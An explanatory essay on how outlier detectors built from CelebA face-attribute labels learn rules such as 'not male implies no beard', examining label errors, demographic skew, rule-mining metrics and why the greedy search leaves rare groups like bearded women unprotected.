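# Demographic assumptions in rules learned from face-attribute data, and the people those rules reject

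## Face attributes, logical rules and outlier detection

A face attribute is a yes-or-no property that someone assigns to a photograph of a face, such as having a beard, wearing lipstick, having grey hair or looking young. Researchers have gathered such labels for hundreds of thousands of photographs, mainly to train attribute classifiers, which are neural networks that predict the attributes of a new image. The same labels can also yield logical rules. If almost all the bearded faces in a collection are labelled male, a program can learn the rule "a face not labelled male has no beard" and treat later images that break it as suspect, even though some real people do break it. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) describes a program that learned this rule from the CelebA dataset.

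### The CelebA dataset

The CelebFaces Attributes dataset (CelebA) contains 202,599 images of 10,177 celebrities, about twenty per person, according to its project page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*. MMLAB, the laboratory at The Chinese University of Hong Kong that built the dataset, collected the pictures from the internet and permits only non-commercial research with them. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) introduced the dataset in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* and report that professional photographers took the pictures. For comparison, they also collected 3,876 faces that ordinary users had photographed with mobile phones, which they treat as a different distribution.

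Each image has forty binary attributes, with no value for "cannot tell", which makes about eight million labels in total. Some attributes describe hair (Blond Hair, Bald, Goatee, No Beard), some describe things people wear (Eyeglasses, Wearing Lipstick, Wearing Necktie), and some are matters of opinion (Attractive, Big Nose). No attribute records ethnicity, and only Pale Skin concerns skin tone, so the labels alone cannot show how a rule treats people of different ethnic groups.

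A professional labelling company supplied the CelebA attribute values. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), who audited the labels in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, point out that the original paper does not describe the labelling procedure or estimate how accurate or consistent the results are.

CelebA records gender in a single attribute, Male, with the values 1 and −1. None of its forty attributes is called *Female*, so users supply that word themselves. *Illumination and Shadows in Head Rotation* (2023), a study of image generators, lists −1 as "female" in its key to the coding. The annotators worked from photographs, so the value records how a face looked to a stranger. In *Attention IoU* (2025), Serianni, Zhu and colleagues object that a binary label reduces people's presentation to two categories and assumes that presentation matches identity. They add that the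 standard CelebA's creators applied is unknown. They still use the label because other research on bias in vision models uses it.

That literature relies heavily on CelebA. Serianni and colleagues count it among the most widely used benchmarks for facial recognition, image generation and methods meant to reduce bias. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for techniques that remove a concept from a vision model's internal representations, still includes CelebA and uses Male as the attribute to classify.

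### Implications and violations

"A face not labelled male has no beard" is an implication, a statement of the form "if A then B", which logicians write A → B. Its meaning is fixed by a list of the cases in which it is true. An implication is false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case. Put "not labelled male" for A and "no beard" for B, and the possible cases sort all of CelebA into four groups:

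| Labelled male? | Beard? | "Not male implies no beard" | Images in CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | True | 118,026 |
| No | Yes | False | 139 |
| Yes | No | True | 51,132 |
| Yes | Yes | True | 33,302 |

The counts come from three published numbers and some subtraction. Added up over the training, validation and test parts of the dataset, the figures in *SwordBench* give 84,434 images labelled male and 169,158 with the attribute No Beard marked true. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *LogicNet*, a paper on making attribute predictions consistent with one another, found 139 images with both Male and No Beard marked false. ("Beard" in the table means only that No Beard is false. Wu, Tian and their co-authors note that CelebA's labels treat a moustache as a type of beard.)

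Those 139 images violate the rule because A holds and B does not. They make up about one in 850 of the faces not labelled male, and one in 240 of the faces with a beard. Because the count is based on labels, an annotator's error on either attribute can put an image into that row or keep it out, so the figure is not a reliable count of bearded women.

In the two lower rows, a man with a full beard and a clean-shaven man both satisfy the rule, because the condition "not labelled male" fails for both and the implication is then automatically true. Logicians call this vacuous truth. The 42% of CelebA images labelled male therefore cannot break the rule, whatever is on the person's chin, so only the other 58% are at risk of breaking it.

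Negating both halves of "not male implies no beard" and swapping them gives the contrapositive, "beard implies male", which is logically the same statement. Both are false only for a face that has a beard and lacks the label male, which is again the row with 139 images. The rule can also be written without an "if": every face is labelled male, or has no beard, or both. The first wording sounds like a remark about women's chins and the second like a test of who counts as a man, but a system that adopts one wording has adopted all three. The converse, "no beard implies not male", does not follow, and it would be false for the 51,132 images of clean-shaven men.

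Kirchheim and Ortmeier write the rule in the notation of first-order logic:

∀x ¬MALE(x) → NO_BEARD(x)

The sign ∀x means "for every input x", and ¬ means "not". As a claim about CelebA's labels, the formula is false, since one counterexample would refute it and there are 139. A detector instead checks the formula on one image at a time and takes a false result as evidence that the image is an outlier, not that the rule is wrong.

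No one annotates a new photograph, so attribute classifiers supply the values. A bearded man will therefore also violate the rule if the classifiers label him as not male, and so will a woman if they label a shadow on her jaw as a beard.

### Scores, thresholds and flags

Photographs are checked against rules because neural networks do well on inputs that resemble their training data but can fail badly on anything else. Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2024), in *Out of Distribution Detection With Logical Reasoning*, write that on such unfamiliar inputs networks "tend to make egregiously wrong predictions with high confidence". For example, a classifier trained on traffic signs can only output traffic signs, so it will label a picture of a dog as one.

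An outlier detector runs beside a classifier as a safeguard, flagging inputs that do not seem to come from the distribution behind the training data. Such inputs are called out-of-distribution, or OOD. In their summary for lay readers, Kirchheim and Ortmeier give the example of a blue stop sign. A person notices the wrong color at once because stop signs are red. A detector that looks only for unusual patterns in the network's internal signals may miss it, and even if it flags the sign, its output doesn't explain why. With a rule such as "stop signs are red octagons", a detector can flag the sign and give the reason.

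Outlier detectors work in two steps. First, a function D gives the input x an outlier score, which is higher the less x resembles the training data. The system then flags x as an outlier if D(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold. One simple score is the negative of the probability that the classifier gives to its most likely class. An image classified with probability 0.99 scores −0.99, and one classified with probability 0.40 scores −0.40. If τ is −0.5, the system flags only the second image, because −0.40 is above the threshold.

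Someone has to choose the threshold τ. A lower threshold catches more of the real outliers but also flags more legitimate inputs. The false flag rate, which is the share of legitimate inputs that get flagged, is hard to interpret without the threshold, so researchers often report it at the threshold that catches 95% of the outliers and call it FPR95 (FPR stands for false positive rate). The function that computes it in pytorch-ood, a software library that Kirchheim helped to write, uses 95% by default (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*).

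Among Kirchheim and Ortmeier's detectors trained without example outliers, the best has an FPR95 of 14.17% on CelebA, meaning it flags about one legitimate face in seven when set to catch 95% of outliers. The legitimate images in this test are CelebA photographs, and the outliers come from other sources, including pictures of places, wildlife and random noise. A CelebA photograph of a bearded woman therefore counts as legitimate, and flagging it is a false positive.

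The other standard measure does without a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly drawn outlier gets a higher score than a randomly drawn legitimate input. Suppose four legitimate images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three outliers score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. That makes twelve pairs, and in eleven of them the outlier has the higher score (the exception is 0.5 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. (A sentence in the 2025 paper has the two kinds of input the wrong way round. The formula beneath it is right.)

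Both measures average over all legitimate inputs, so they can hide errors concentrated in a small group. A detector that flagged all 139 of CelebA's rule-breaking images and no other face in the dataset would have an overall false flag rate of only 0.07%, but a rate of 100% within that group. AUROC would barely change either. Even if all 139 images scored higher than every real outlier, they could lower it by no more than 0.07 percentage points, and the smallest standard error that Kirchheim and Ortmeier report for any AUROC on CelebA is 0.42 points. The drop would be too small to distinguish from variation between training runs. Checking whether a detector treats a group badly therefore requires computing the false flag rate within that group.

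### The 2025 detector and its authors' warning

Kirchheim and Ortmeier, computer scientists at the University of Magdeburg, presented their outlier detector at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025. Attribute classifiers trained on CelebA predict what is in a picture, and the system checks the predictions against five rules, including "Not male implies no beard", that a search program selected using the data. The rules are part of a Markov logic network, a probability model in which each rule has a numerical weight, so a violation shifts the outlier score by a learned amount.

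They also single out this rule for concern in their impact statement, a short passage on possible effects on society that ICML papers include. They quote the rule in full and write that such rules "may be considered culturally or contextually insensitive", because they might not capture the diversity of people outside the training data. More generally, they write that their rule-learning method brings "the possibility of embedding discriminatory biases against underrepresented minority classes". They also argue that readable rules at least make a bias easier to find and correct.

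The warning concerns a possibility, which the statement does not quantify. "Underrepresented" should be read relative to the dataset, because what a program learns from CelebA depends on how rare a combination of attributes is among its 202,599 celebrity photographs, not on how rare it is in the world. A group that is common in some population can still be nearly absent from the data.

If someone in such a group breaks a rule, their photograph may be rejected, their face relabelled, or their image removed from the data.

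## How sampling, labelling and custom make a pattern look like a rule

Whether a broken rule is a good reason to distrust a photograph depends on why the rule holds in the first place. A program that learns rules from CelebA has only the labels to go on, and five quite different things can make a pattern in those labels look like a rule:

| What makes it hold | Example | What an exception would be |
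|---|---|---|
| Definition | A face with a goatee does not have "no beard" | A labelling mistake, or another use of the word "beard" |
| Occlusion | A face under a hat is not bald | A hat that leaves a bare scalp showing |
| Bodily frequency | A face not labelled male has no beard | A woman with a visible beard |
| Custom | A face with lipstick is not labelled male | A man who wears lipstick |
| Sampling accident | Every face is young | Anyone who looks older |

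Only the goatee rule holds for every person, because a goatee is a kind of beard. Labels can still break such a rule. In the LogicNet paper, Wu and colleagues found 235 CelebA images marked as having both a moustache and no beard, although CelebA's labels count a moustache as a beard. An annotator who used "beard" only for hair on the chin would see no contradiction. Roughly one CelebA image in twenty has a moustache, so these 235 images make "moustache implies beard" fail for 2 or 3% of the faces it applies to. That rule is true by definition, yet it fails more often than "beard implies male", which is not true by definition and fails for only 0.4%. Counting exceptions is therefore a poor way to find out which rules are safe.

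The hat rule describes photographs rather than people. A bald man in a hat is still bald, but nobody looking at the picture can tell, and CelebA's annotators had to answer yes or no anyway. When Wu and colleagues relabelled a different attribute, Mouth Slightly Open, for their label audit, they added a third value for images in which something, such as a microphone, hides the mouth. They used it for 797 images, and there may be more such images, since they checked only about 30% of the dataset by hand.

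Sex hormones drive beard growth, so most women, though not all, never grow a visible beard. Wearing lipstick is a matter of custom, which varies with place and decade. Kirchheim and Ortmeier's search program selected five rules. One of them, "every face is young", reflects only whose pictures ended up in the collection. Another, "wearing lipstick implies no beard", depends on both biology and custom, and a bearded person of any gender breaks it by putting on lipstick.

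Researchers do not always distinguish between these kinds. *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2023) lists "not male" with a beard as a logical inconsistency, alongside "no beard" with a goatee. The LogicNet paper treats the labels of the 139 bearded faces not labelled male as inconsistent, but it describes its strictest class of forbidden combinations as "impossible in most cases", which means they are possible in some.

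### Who is in CelebA

*Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder* (2026), a study of face perception that trained models on four face datasets, notes that CelebA "was not constructed to be demographically balanced". The dataset does not record age in years, ethnicity or occupation, so anyone studying its demographic makeup has to estimate it.

*FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) drew 3,000 random faces from each public face dataset that lacked race labels and had annotators label the faces by race. Most of the datasets leaned towards White faces, especially those built from pictures of celebrities and politicians. The paper attributes this to the sources, mainly newspapers, Wikipedia and web searches, which White people use more and appear in more often. It also released a dataset with a more even racial mix, and a classifier trained on it that predicts race, gender and age.

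Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, ran that classifier on a random sample of about 1,500 CelebA images. It classified 54% of the faces as White, 21% as Middle Eastern, 10% as Black, 6.5% as Latino, 5% as East Asian, 3% as Indian and under 1% as Southeast Asian. These are guesses from appearance, and the Middle Eastern share is high enough to suggest misclassification. Three non-expert annotators also judged skin type by eye on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin by its reaction to the sun. They put 78% of the sample in the two lightest types, compared with about 19% of people worldwide, and 2% in the darkest type, compared with 12% worldwide.

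The age skew is just as large. The classifier placed 74% of the sample between 20 and 39, compared with 32% of the world's population, and about 4% at 60 or over, compared with 15%. Age estimates from photographs are imprecise. On a separate set of synthetic faces, the classifier chose the same age bracket as the set's own labels (another model's predictions) only 73% of the time. Still, errors of one bracket would not produce a gap this large. CelebA's annotators also applied the label Young to 74% of the 10,136 images that Wu and colleagues compared in their audit. The rule "every face is young" therefore fails for about a quarter of the collection it came from, and it would fail far more often in a population with an ordinary spread of ages.

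The audit by Lafargue and colleagues also splits its results by gender, but those figures are hard to use. The totals add up only if about 31% of the people in the sample were women, whereas 58% of CelebA's images are not labelled male. A random sample of 1,500 would almost never differ from the full dataset by that much.

Everyone in CelebA is a celebrity, but the dataset does not record what made them famous. This matters because people's looks affect whether they become famous. Kärkkäinen and Joo point out that actors may be more attractive than typical people and politicians older, and that professional photographers take their pictures in a limited range of situations. A rule learned from such pictures therefore describes how people look when they expect to be photographed. An actress on a red carpet, for example, has often spent an hour with a make-up artist and has probably removed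 any hair on her chin.

Better sampling would improve the mix of ages and skin tones more than it would improve the rules, because rules concern combinations of attributes. CelebA's 40 yes-or-no attributes allow 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion, and it has 202,599 images. Many of the combinations are absurd, but many that real people have will be missing or rare in any dataset of this size. Kärkkäinen and Joo accept that nobody can balance a dataset across all the combinations outside a laboratory. The images are also not independent. CelebA has about twenty per celebrity, so all 139 rule-breaking images could come from fewer than ten people.

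### Real people who break the rules

Of the 118,165 images not labelled male, 139 (0.12%) have a beard label. This share may not be directly comparable with the rate of hirsutism, which means coarse, dark hair growing where it is typical of men. Physicians commonly estimate that 5 to 10% of women of reproductive age have the condition. At that rate, about 5,900 to 11,800 of the images would show a woman with hirsutism, at least forty times the number with a beard label.

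The two numbers measure different things, though. A diagnosis of hirsutism takes in the whole body. Doctors usually score nine areas from 0 to 4, and only the upper lip and chin are on the face. A common cut-off is a total of about 8, though specialists use different ones for different populations, and a woman can reach it with hair on her abdomen, arms and thighs and none on her chin. Many women who do have chin hair shave, pluck or laser it, so a camera would not pick it up, and most people would not call a few dark hairs a beard. The share of women with a visible beard must be far below 5%, but good estimates are hard to find.

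The clinical figure does show that the beard rule depends on grooming as well as biology, since many more women could break it than do. A woman who stops shaving her chin, or who adopts the Sikh practice of leaving hair uncut, can start to break the rule within weeks.

For trans and non-binary people, much depends on how a stranger or a classifier reads the face. A trans man with a beard satisfies the beard rule if the classifier labels him male and breaks it otherwise. A trans woman with a visible beard shadow may break the rule because the classifier has labelled her female. A non-binary person with a full beard and lipstick breaks the rule "wearing lipstick implies no beard" under either gender label. Surveys in the United States estimate that between about 0.5 and 2% of adults are trans or non-binary, depending on how the question is worded. Most of them will not break any of these rules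 on a given day.

CelebA gives a learner little evidence about people who identify outside the gender binary. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) describes a review of people in CelebA and in Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older collection of news photographs. The reviewers labelled people's gender presentation by hand and found nobody who identified outside the binary, which the paper calls a major limitation of both datasets. CelebA's 10,177 celebrities may still include such people, because some people come out years after a picture is taken and the picture's label does not change.

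Men who wear make-up are also scarce in the labels. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, computed Pearson correlations between the attributes across all 202,599 images, on a scale from −1 (perfect opposites) to 1 (perfect agreement). Male has a correlation of −0.789 with Wearing Lipstick and −0.667 with Heavy Makeup. With about 47% of the images labelled as wearing lipstick, a correlation of −0.789 means that only a few hundred faces can be labelled both male and wearing lipstick, well under 1% of the faces labelled male.

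More men in CelebA were surely wearing make-up than were labelled as wearing it, because actors of either sex routinely wear it for the camera. Make-up that evens out a man's skin does not look like make-up, so annotators are unlikely to have marked it, and the labels mostly record conventionally feminine make-up.

### Mistakes in the labels

Wu and colleagues audited the labels in three parts, each measuring something different. First, to measure how far careful people agree about a face, two annotators independently assigned all forty attributes to 1,000 random CelebA images. Only twelve attributes reached 95% agreement, and on High Cheekbones the two disagreed about 512 of the 1,000 images, which is no better than chance.

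Next, they looked for pairs of images in CelebA that show the same photograph with different brightness or other edits, and found 5,068. The two images in a pair should have identical labels, but all forty attributes had contradictory labels for at least some of the pairs.

Finally, for the twelve attributes that people can label consistently, they checked CelebA's own values. Two people relabelled at least 500 images for each original value, settled their disagreements, and compared the result with what CelebA has. The attributes that matter most for the rules came out as follows:

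| Attribute | Disagreements between two annotators, per 1,000 images | Contradictions in 5,068 duplicate pairs | CelebA label "true" wrong | CelebA label "false" wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 23 | 12 | 4.2% | 0.18% |
| No Beard | 34 | 119 | 1.19% | 39.2% |
| Gray Hair | 37 | 49 | 17.0% | 3.78% |
| Wearing Lipstick | 133 | 159 | not checked | not checked |
| Young | 169 | 190 | not checked | not checked |

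CelebA records a beard as "No Beard = false", but the auditors found no beard on 39.2% of the faces with that label. The two annotators in the first part had disagreed about No Beard only 34 times in 1,000, so the attribute itself is not too vague to label. Wu and colleagues suspect that short facial hair caused the errors, since people differ on whether stubble counts as a beard, but they call this speculation because nobody outside the labelling company knows how it worked.

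Stubble cannot be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues, from the same research group, reviewed the images labelled as bearded in CelebA to build a more detailed facial-hair dataset. They found that a large fraction showed no facial hair and that 253 did not contain a face.

A learner cannot separate such mistakes from real exceptions because it receives only each image's labels. Suppose annotators wrongly marked a beard on one in every 1,000 of the 118,165 CelebA faces not labelled male, and one in every 5,000 really had one. The dataset would then contain about 118 mistakes and 24 pictures of bearded women, for a total of 142 images that break the rule. If the two rates were swapped, most of the exceptions would be real bearded women, but the total would still be 142, close to the actual 139. A program that weights rules by how often they hold would learn the same thing from either dataset.

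The 39.2% error rate is an average over all the faces CelebA marks as bearded, and 99.6% of those are also labelled male. A random sample of 500 would include only about two of the 139 images that break the rule. The error rate among the 139 could therefore be almost anything, and the average does not show that about 54 of them are mistakes.

The error rate for Male doesn't help either. The auditors checked 563 images labelled not male and found one error, a rate of 0.18%. With only one error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.005% to 1%, which would mean between 5 and roughly 1,200 men labelled not male across the dataset. The audit does not report how many such men have beards.

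Mistakes may be more common among the 139 images than elsewhere, because when a combination is rare, even a low error rate can produce more false cases than real ones. On the other hand, an annotator who noticed a beard on a woman may have looked twice. Checking the 139 images would take an afternoon and would settle which of them show a beard, but not who is a woman, since that is not always visible in a photograph.

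### Custom and the binary gender label

Custom affects the data through what people wear and how annotators interpret what they see. In CelebA, lipstick tracks the gender label more closely than beards do, because so many men shave. The correlation between Male and Wearing Lipstick is −0.789, while the correlation between Male and No Beard, calculated from the dataset's counts, is −0.52.

Park and He also bundled the attributes that tend to occur together. One bundle combines No Beard with Young, Wearing Lipstick, Heavy Makeup, Wavy Hair, earrings and necklaces. Another combines Male with goatees, moustaches, grey hair, baldness, double chins and neckties. The pattern was much the same when they left Male out. They point out that nothing about a necktie is biologically male, but a program cannot learn this from labels alone.

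A neural network trained to predict Male could get a long way on make-up alone. Someone who saw nothing but the lipstick label, and guessed "male" whenever it was absent, would agree with CelebA's gender label on about 88% of the images. Nearly all the misses would be faces without lipstick that are not labelled male, some 23,000 of them. A correlation does not prove that a given classifier takes this shortcut, and a good one must use other cues as well, since 88% is well short of what such classifiers achieve. (The one that Lafargue and colleagues used agreed with their annotators on 97% of their CelebA sample.)

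To the extent that a classifier relies on make-up and hair, its errors will fall on people who don't follow the custom. It is more likely to label a woman with cropped hair and no make-up as male, and a bearded man in lipstick as not male. The man then breaks two of the rules Kirchheim and Ortmeier published, the one about lipstick and the one about gender.

Annotators' own customs can also shape the labels. The clearest evidence is the attribute Attractive, which is purely a matter of opinion. Among faces that Park and He assigned to the bundle with youth and make-up, annotators labelled as attractive 75% of those not labelled male and 28% of those labelled male. In the bundle with grey hair and beards, the figures were 6% and 10%, though the 6% rests on few images. The comparison fits the familiar double standard about ageing, but it does not show that annotators would have judged the same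 face differently had they thought it was a man's. Custom may also affect the labels for lipstick, on which careful annotators disagreed 133 times in 1,000. Annotators who cannot tell whether someone is wearing lipstick may well go by the person's apparent gender, which would make the rule look firmer than people's habits are.

The gender label has only two values, which hides disagreement among the people who assign it. For their dataset, Kärkkäinen and Joo asked three workers about each face and accepted any answer that two of them gave. If all three differed, they asked three more people, and they discarded the image if those could not agree either. This is a sensible precaution for race, which has seven categories, but three workers choosing between two genders can never all differ. A face that divided the workers two to one is therefore recorded the same way as a face all three agreed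 on. Lafargue and colleagues also settled gender by majority vote among three annotators, and acknowledge that the result does not adequately represent transgender people, among others.

Park and He note that CelebA's documentation contains little about how its annotators handled ambiguous faces. They also warn that a label like Male, which has no category for non-binary people, can reinforce the assumption that identity is visible in a face.

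People use beards as evidence of gender, and CelebA's annotators presumably did too. If an annotator took a bearded woman for a man, her picture is counted among the 33,302 images labelled male and bearded, which support the beard rule, rather than among the 139 exceptions to it.

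## How a program extracts rules from the data

The simplest way to extract rules from labelled images is to count. For each pair of attributes A and B, a program counts the images that have A, checks how many of them also have B, and writes down "A implies B" if there are few enough exceptions. The usual measures come from research in the 1990s on which products shoppers buy together. If N is the number of images and #(A) the number in which A is true, they are:

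- support = #(A) / N, the share of the data to which the rule applies
- confidence = #(A and B) / #(A), the share of those images in which the rule holds
- lift = confidence / (#(B) / N), which compares the confidence with how common B is anyway

(Many textbooks use #(A and B) for the support. For a rule with few exceptions this hardly changes the result.)

"Not male implies no beard" applies to the 118,165 CelebA images not labelled male, so its support is 58.3%. Wu and colleagues counted 139 exceptions, so its confidence is 118,026 / 118,165, or 99.88%. Since 83.5% of all CelebA faces have no beard, the lift is 0.9988 / 0.835, or about 1.20. The lift is low because beardless faces are so common in the dataset. Even a rule without exceptions that ends in "no beard" would have a lift of only 1 / 0.835, also about 1.20.

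The same 139 images are exceptions to the contrapositive, "beard implies male", but its numbers are quite different, with a support of 16.5%, a confidence of 99.58% and a lift of 2.39. A program that ranks rules by lift would place one wording well above the other.

Someone also has to decide how many exceptions a rule may have. *When Rule Violations Are Rare* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) mines rules from image and video labels with default minimums of 5% support and 99.5% confidence. The program was not run on CelebA, and it accepts only attributes that are present as conditions. If it also accepted negated attributes, either wording of the beard rule would meet both thresholds. "Not male implies no beard" would still pass with 590 exceptions, four times as many as it has in CelebA.

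Applied to CelebA, these thresholds would allow some rules that reflect only social custom. According to *SwordBench*, 99.76% of the people wearing a necktie in the training images are labelled male, so "necktie implies male" passes. "Bald implies male" has a confidence of 99.63% but fails because only 2.3% of the faces are bald. Park and He's published correlations imply that about 0.3% of the faces with heavy make-up and about 0.6% of those with lipstick are labelled male. Ascárate and colleagues also accept a rule of the form "A implies not B" if at most 0.5% of the A images have B, so "heavy make-up implies not male" would pass and "lipstick implies not male" would narrowly fail, though I doubt anyone would defend treating the two differently.

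### The greedy search

Counting finds rules that are mostly true, but those rules may not help detect outliers. Kirchheim and Ortmeier instead select rules by how much they improve a detector. They didn't need to do this for traffic signs, because the shape and colour of each sign are known in advance and they could write the rules down. There is no such list for faces. They give the example of a plausible rule that people with grey hair are not young, but note that there may be exceptions.

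They began by choosing fourteen of CelebA's forty attributes. The paper names only the six that appear in the final rules. A candidate rule could be a single attribute, such as "young", or an implication between two, and any attribute could be negated. This gave 702 candidates. (The number is a little odd. Thirteen attributes give exactly 702 if every pairing is allowed, and fourteen give 812.)

Many of the candidates must repeat other candidates in different words, because fourteen attributes allow only 392 logically distinct statements of these kinds, excluding those that are always true. Once the program has accepted "not male implies no beard", adding "beard implies male" gives the detector no new information. The order of the list may therefore be all that determines which of the two wordings is published.

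Trying every possible set of rules would mean testing 2⁷⁰² sets, a number with 212 digits. Kirchheim and Ortmeier use a greedy search instead, which considers each candidate once:

1. Start with no rules and a baseline AUROC.
2. Add the next candidate to the current rules and fit the weights of all the rules on the training faces.
3. Measure the detector's AUROC on a validation set that contains both faces and outliers.
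4. Keep the candidate if the AUROC has risen by at least one percentage point. Otherwise drop it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the list is finished.

This takes 702 evaluations. The program never revisits a decision, so it may drop a rule that would have been useful combined with a later one, or keep a rule that a later one makes redundant. Kirchheim and Ortmeier acknowledge that the resulting set may not be the best possible.

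The one-point minimum works as a price on complexity. Formally, the search tries to maximise

AUROC − λ × (number of rules)

with λ = 0.01, so each rule has to pay for itself with a point of AUROC. The price is the same for every rule, whoever breaks it.

The outliers in the validation set were close-up photographs of textures, such as knitted wool or cracked paint. The attribute classifiers have no "not a face" output, so even for a picture of knitted wool they output values for Male, No Beard and Wearing Lipstick. The rules can separate wool from faces only if those values form combinations that are unusual for faces.

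### The five rules

The search kept five of the 702 candidates. The table compares them with CelebA's labels, using the counts in *SwordBench*, the 139 exceptions and Park and He's correlations:

| Rule | Images it applies to | Share of those in which it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is young | 202,599 | 77% |
| Heavy make-up implies grey hair | 78,390 | At most about 2% |
| Lipstick implies grey hair | 95,715 | At most about 2% |
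| Lipstick implies no beard | 95,715 | 99.9% |
| Not male implies no beard | 118,165 | 99.9% |

The two rules about grey hair are almost always false. In the training images, 62,555 faces have heavy make-up and 6,896 have grey hair. Of the grey-haired faces, 85% are labelled male, which leaves about 1,000 that are not. Even if all of those wore heavy make-up, and the 200 or so faces labelled male with heavy make-up all had grey hair, the first rule would hold for only about 2% of the faces with heavy make-up. The same reasoning gives about 2% for the lipstick rule.

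A rule's learned weight can be negative, in which case breaking the rule makes an image look more like a face. Make-up without grey hair is very common in CelebA. If it is less common among the classifiers' answers for textures, then "heavy make-up implies grey hair" is a useful rule because faces break it more often. Kirchheim and Ortmeier do not discuss these two rules, so this explanation is a guess, though it is hard to think of another.

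A program that mined rules by counting, with a minimum confidence of 99.5%, would have kept only two of the five rules, the ones about beards. The greedy search tests only whether a rule helps to tell CelebA from photographs of textures, not whether it is true of people or even of CelebA.

### Why a small group barely affects the result

AUROC, which compares pairs of one face and one outlier, can also be written as an average over faces. If there are n faces, and qᵢ is the share of outliers that score higher than face i, then

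AUROC = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / n

Each q lies between 0 and 1, so one face can change the AUROC by at most 1/n, and k faces by at most k/n. In CelebA, 139 of the 202,599 images break the beard rule, so together they can change the AUROC by at most 0.069 percentage points.

The search requires a change of one point, which is about fifteen times as large. Mistakes about one group alone could lower a rule's score by a full point only if that group made up at least 1% of the faces, or 2,026 images in CelebA.

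The search measured AUROC on a validation set of 2,599 CelebA faces. At the same rate as in the full dataset, about two of them would break the beard rule, and ranking both as badly as possible would lower the AUROC by 0.08 points. If the images were drawn independently, there is about a one in six chance that the set contained no such faces. If the split kept each celebrity's pictures together, the set would be more likely to contain none, and also more likely to contain a cluster of several. A larger validation set would give a steadier estimate, but it wouldn't change the group's share of the AUROC.

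As an invented example, suppose the classifiers describe 4% of the textures as bearded and not male, and each of these textures previously scored higher than only half the faces. A rule that moves them above all the faces adds 0.04 × 0.5, or two points of AUROC. The worst possible treatment of every bearded woman in the dataset would subtract only 0.069 points. The program would keep the rule with or without that loss, because the gain from catching pictures of wool and paint is so much larger.

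The search can also keep a rule that is wrong about a large group. "Everyone is young" is false for 45,865 images, nearly a quarter of CelebA, and that many mistakes lower the AUROC. The search kept the rule because the gain on textures exceeded the loss on older faces by at least a point.

### How much depends on the settings

Kirchheim and Ortmeier tested two of the choices behind the search. When they removed the one-point minimum, so that any improvement was enough, the program kept 40 rules and overfitted, meaning that the rules worked better on the validation images than on new ones. With 702 candidates and a few thousand images, some rules will raise the AUROC slightly by luck. Raising the minimum reduced the number of rules and the overfitting up to a point, beyond which performance fell again. The minimum therefore helps limit overfitting, but it also puts a small group's losses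 far below the level that could affect which rules the program keeps.

They also repeated the search with each of their eight test sources, such as the wildlife pictures, in place of textures as the outliers. To keep the comparison fair, they left out that source when measuring the results. Performance depended on the source. Combining the rules with an existing detector usually improved on that detector alone, but rules found with Gaussian noise gave no improvement. Kirchheim and Ortmeier take this as a sign that the outliers used in the search should be varied and realistic.

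The paper reports only the rules learned with textures as the outliers, so it does not show whether the program would still learn the beard rule with different outliers. I expect at least the rules about grey hair to change, since nothing about faces supports them. If the rules do change when wildlife replaces textures, that is another reason not to read them as findings about people.

### Rules without outliers

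*Do Machine Learning Models Learn Statistical Rules Inferred from Data?* (Naik, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an earlier system, SQRL (Statistical Quantile Rule Learning), which avoids outliers altogether. SQRL extracts rules from training data alone and is meant to find basic errors in a model's predictions, such as a "car" that stretches across the whole picture.

Each SQRL rule sets lower and upper limits on a measurement computed from an example, such as the ratio between the sides of a box around a car. The limits must hold for 98% of the training data. A person first supplies a template, such as "if the object is [label], then [measurement] lies between [lower limit] and [upper limit]". The program lists every combination of label and measurement that fits the template, then fills in the limits from the data. From KITTI, a dataset of street scenes for self-driving cars, it derived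 the rule that a car's aspect ratio lies between 0.07 and 2.77.

Limits found in one sample may not hold in another, so when SQRL has validation data, it computes the limits again on that data and keeps the rule only if the two intervals largely coincide. It measures this with the Jaccard index, which is the length of the overlap divided by the length of the range that the two intervals cover together. If the training data gave 0.1 to 2.7 and the validation data gave 0.2 to 2.9, the index would be 2.5 / 2.8, or about 0.89.

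Some of SQRL's rules are logical statements like those of Kirchheim and Ortmeier, but SQRL applies them to batches of examples. For "smoking implies heart disease", it computes an F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, to measure how well the statement predicts heart disease across a batch of 4,096 patients. It then learns the normal range of that score. Because SQRL scores the whole batch rather than checking each smoker, one unusual patient would make almost no difference.

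Naik and colleagues tested SQRL on five tasks. They counted how often a trained model's predictions broke the rules, then tried to correct the model while it was in use. The correction computes a penalty that grows with the distance from the permitted range, up to a maximum of 1. To reduce this penalty, it adjusts a small part of the network (the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals) without needing the correct answers.

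| Task | Rules generated | Rules used | Violations | Violations removed by correction | Model's performance before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease from patient records | 292,129 | 400 | 26,083 | 38.1% | AUROC 80.10 → 80.12 |
| Classifying objects in images | 73,032 | 340 | 7,716 | 22.2% | Accuracy 80.47% → 80.51% |
| Detecting objects in rainy streets | 252 | 252 | 8,108 | 31.4% | Mean average precision 25.49 → 27.01 |
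| Filling gaps in intensive-care records | 35 | 35 | 157,772 | 68.7% | Squared error 0.0077 → 0.0052 |
| Sentiment of financial news | 7,878 | 158 | 578 | 15.7% | Accuracy 84.02% → 86.08% |

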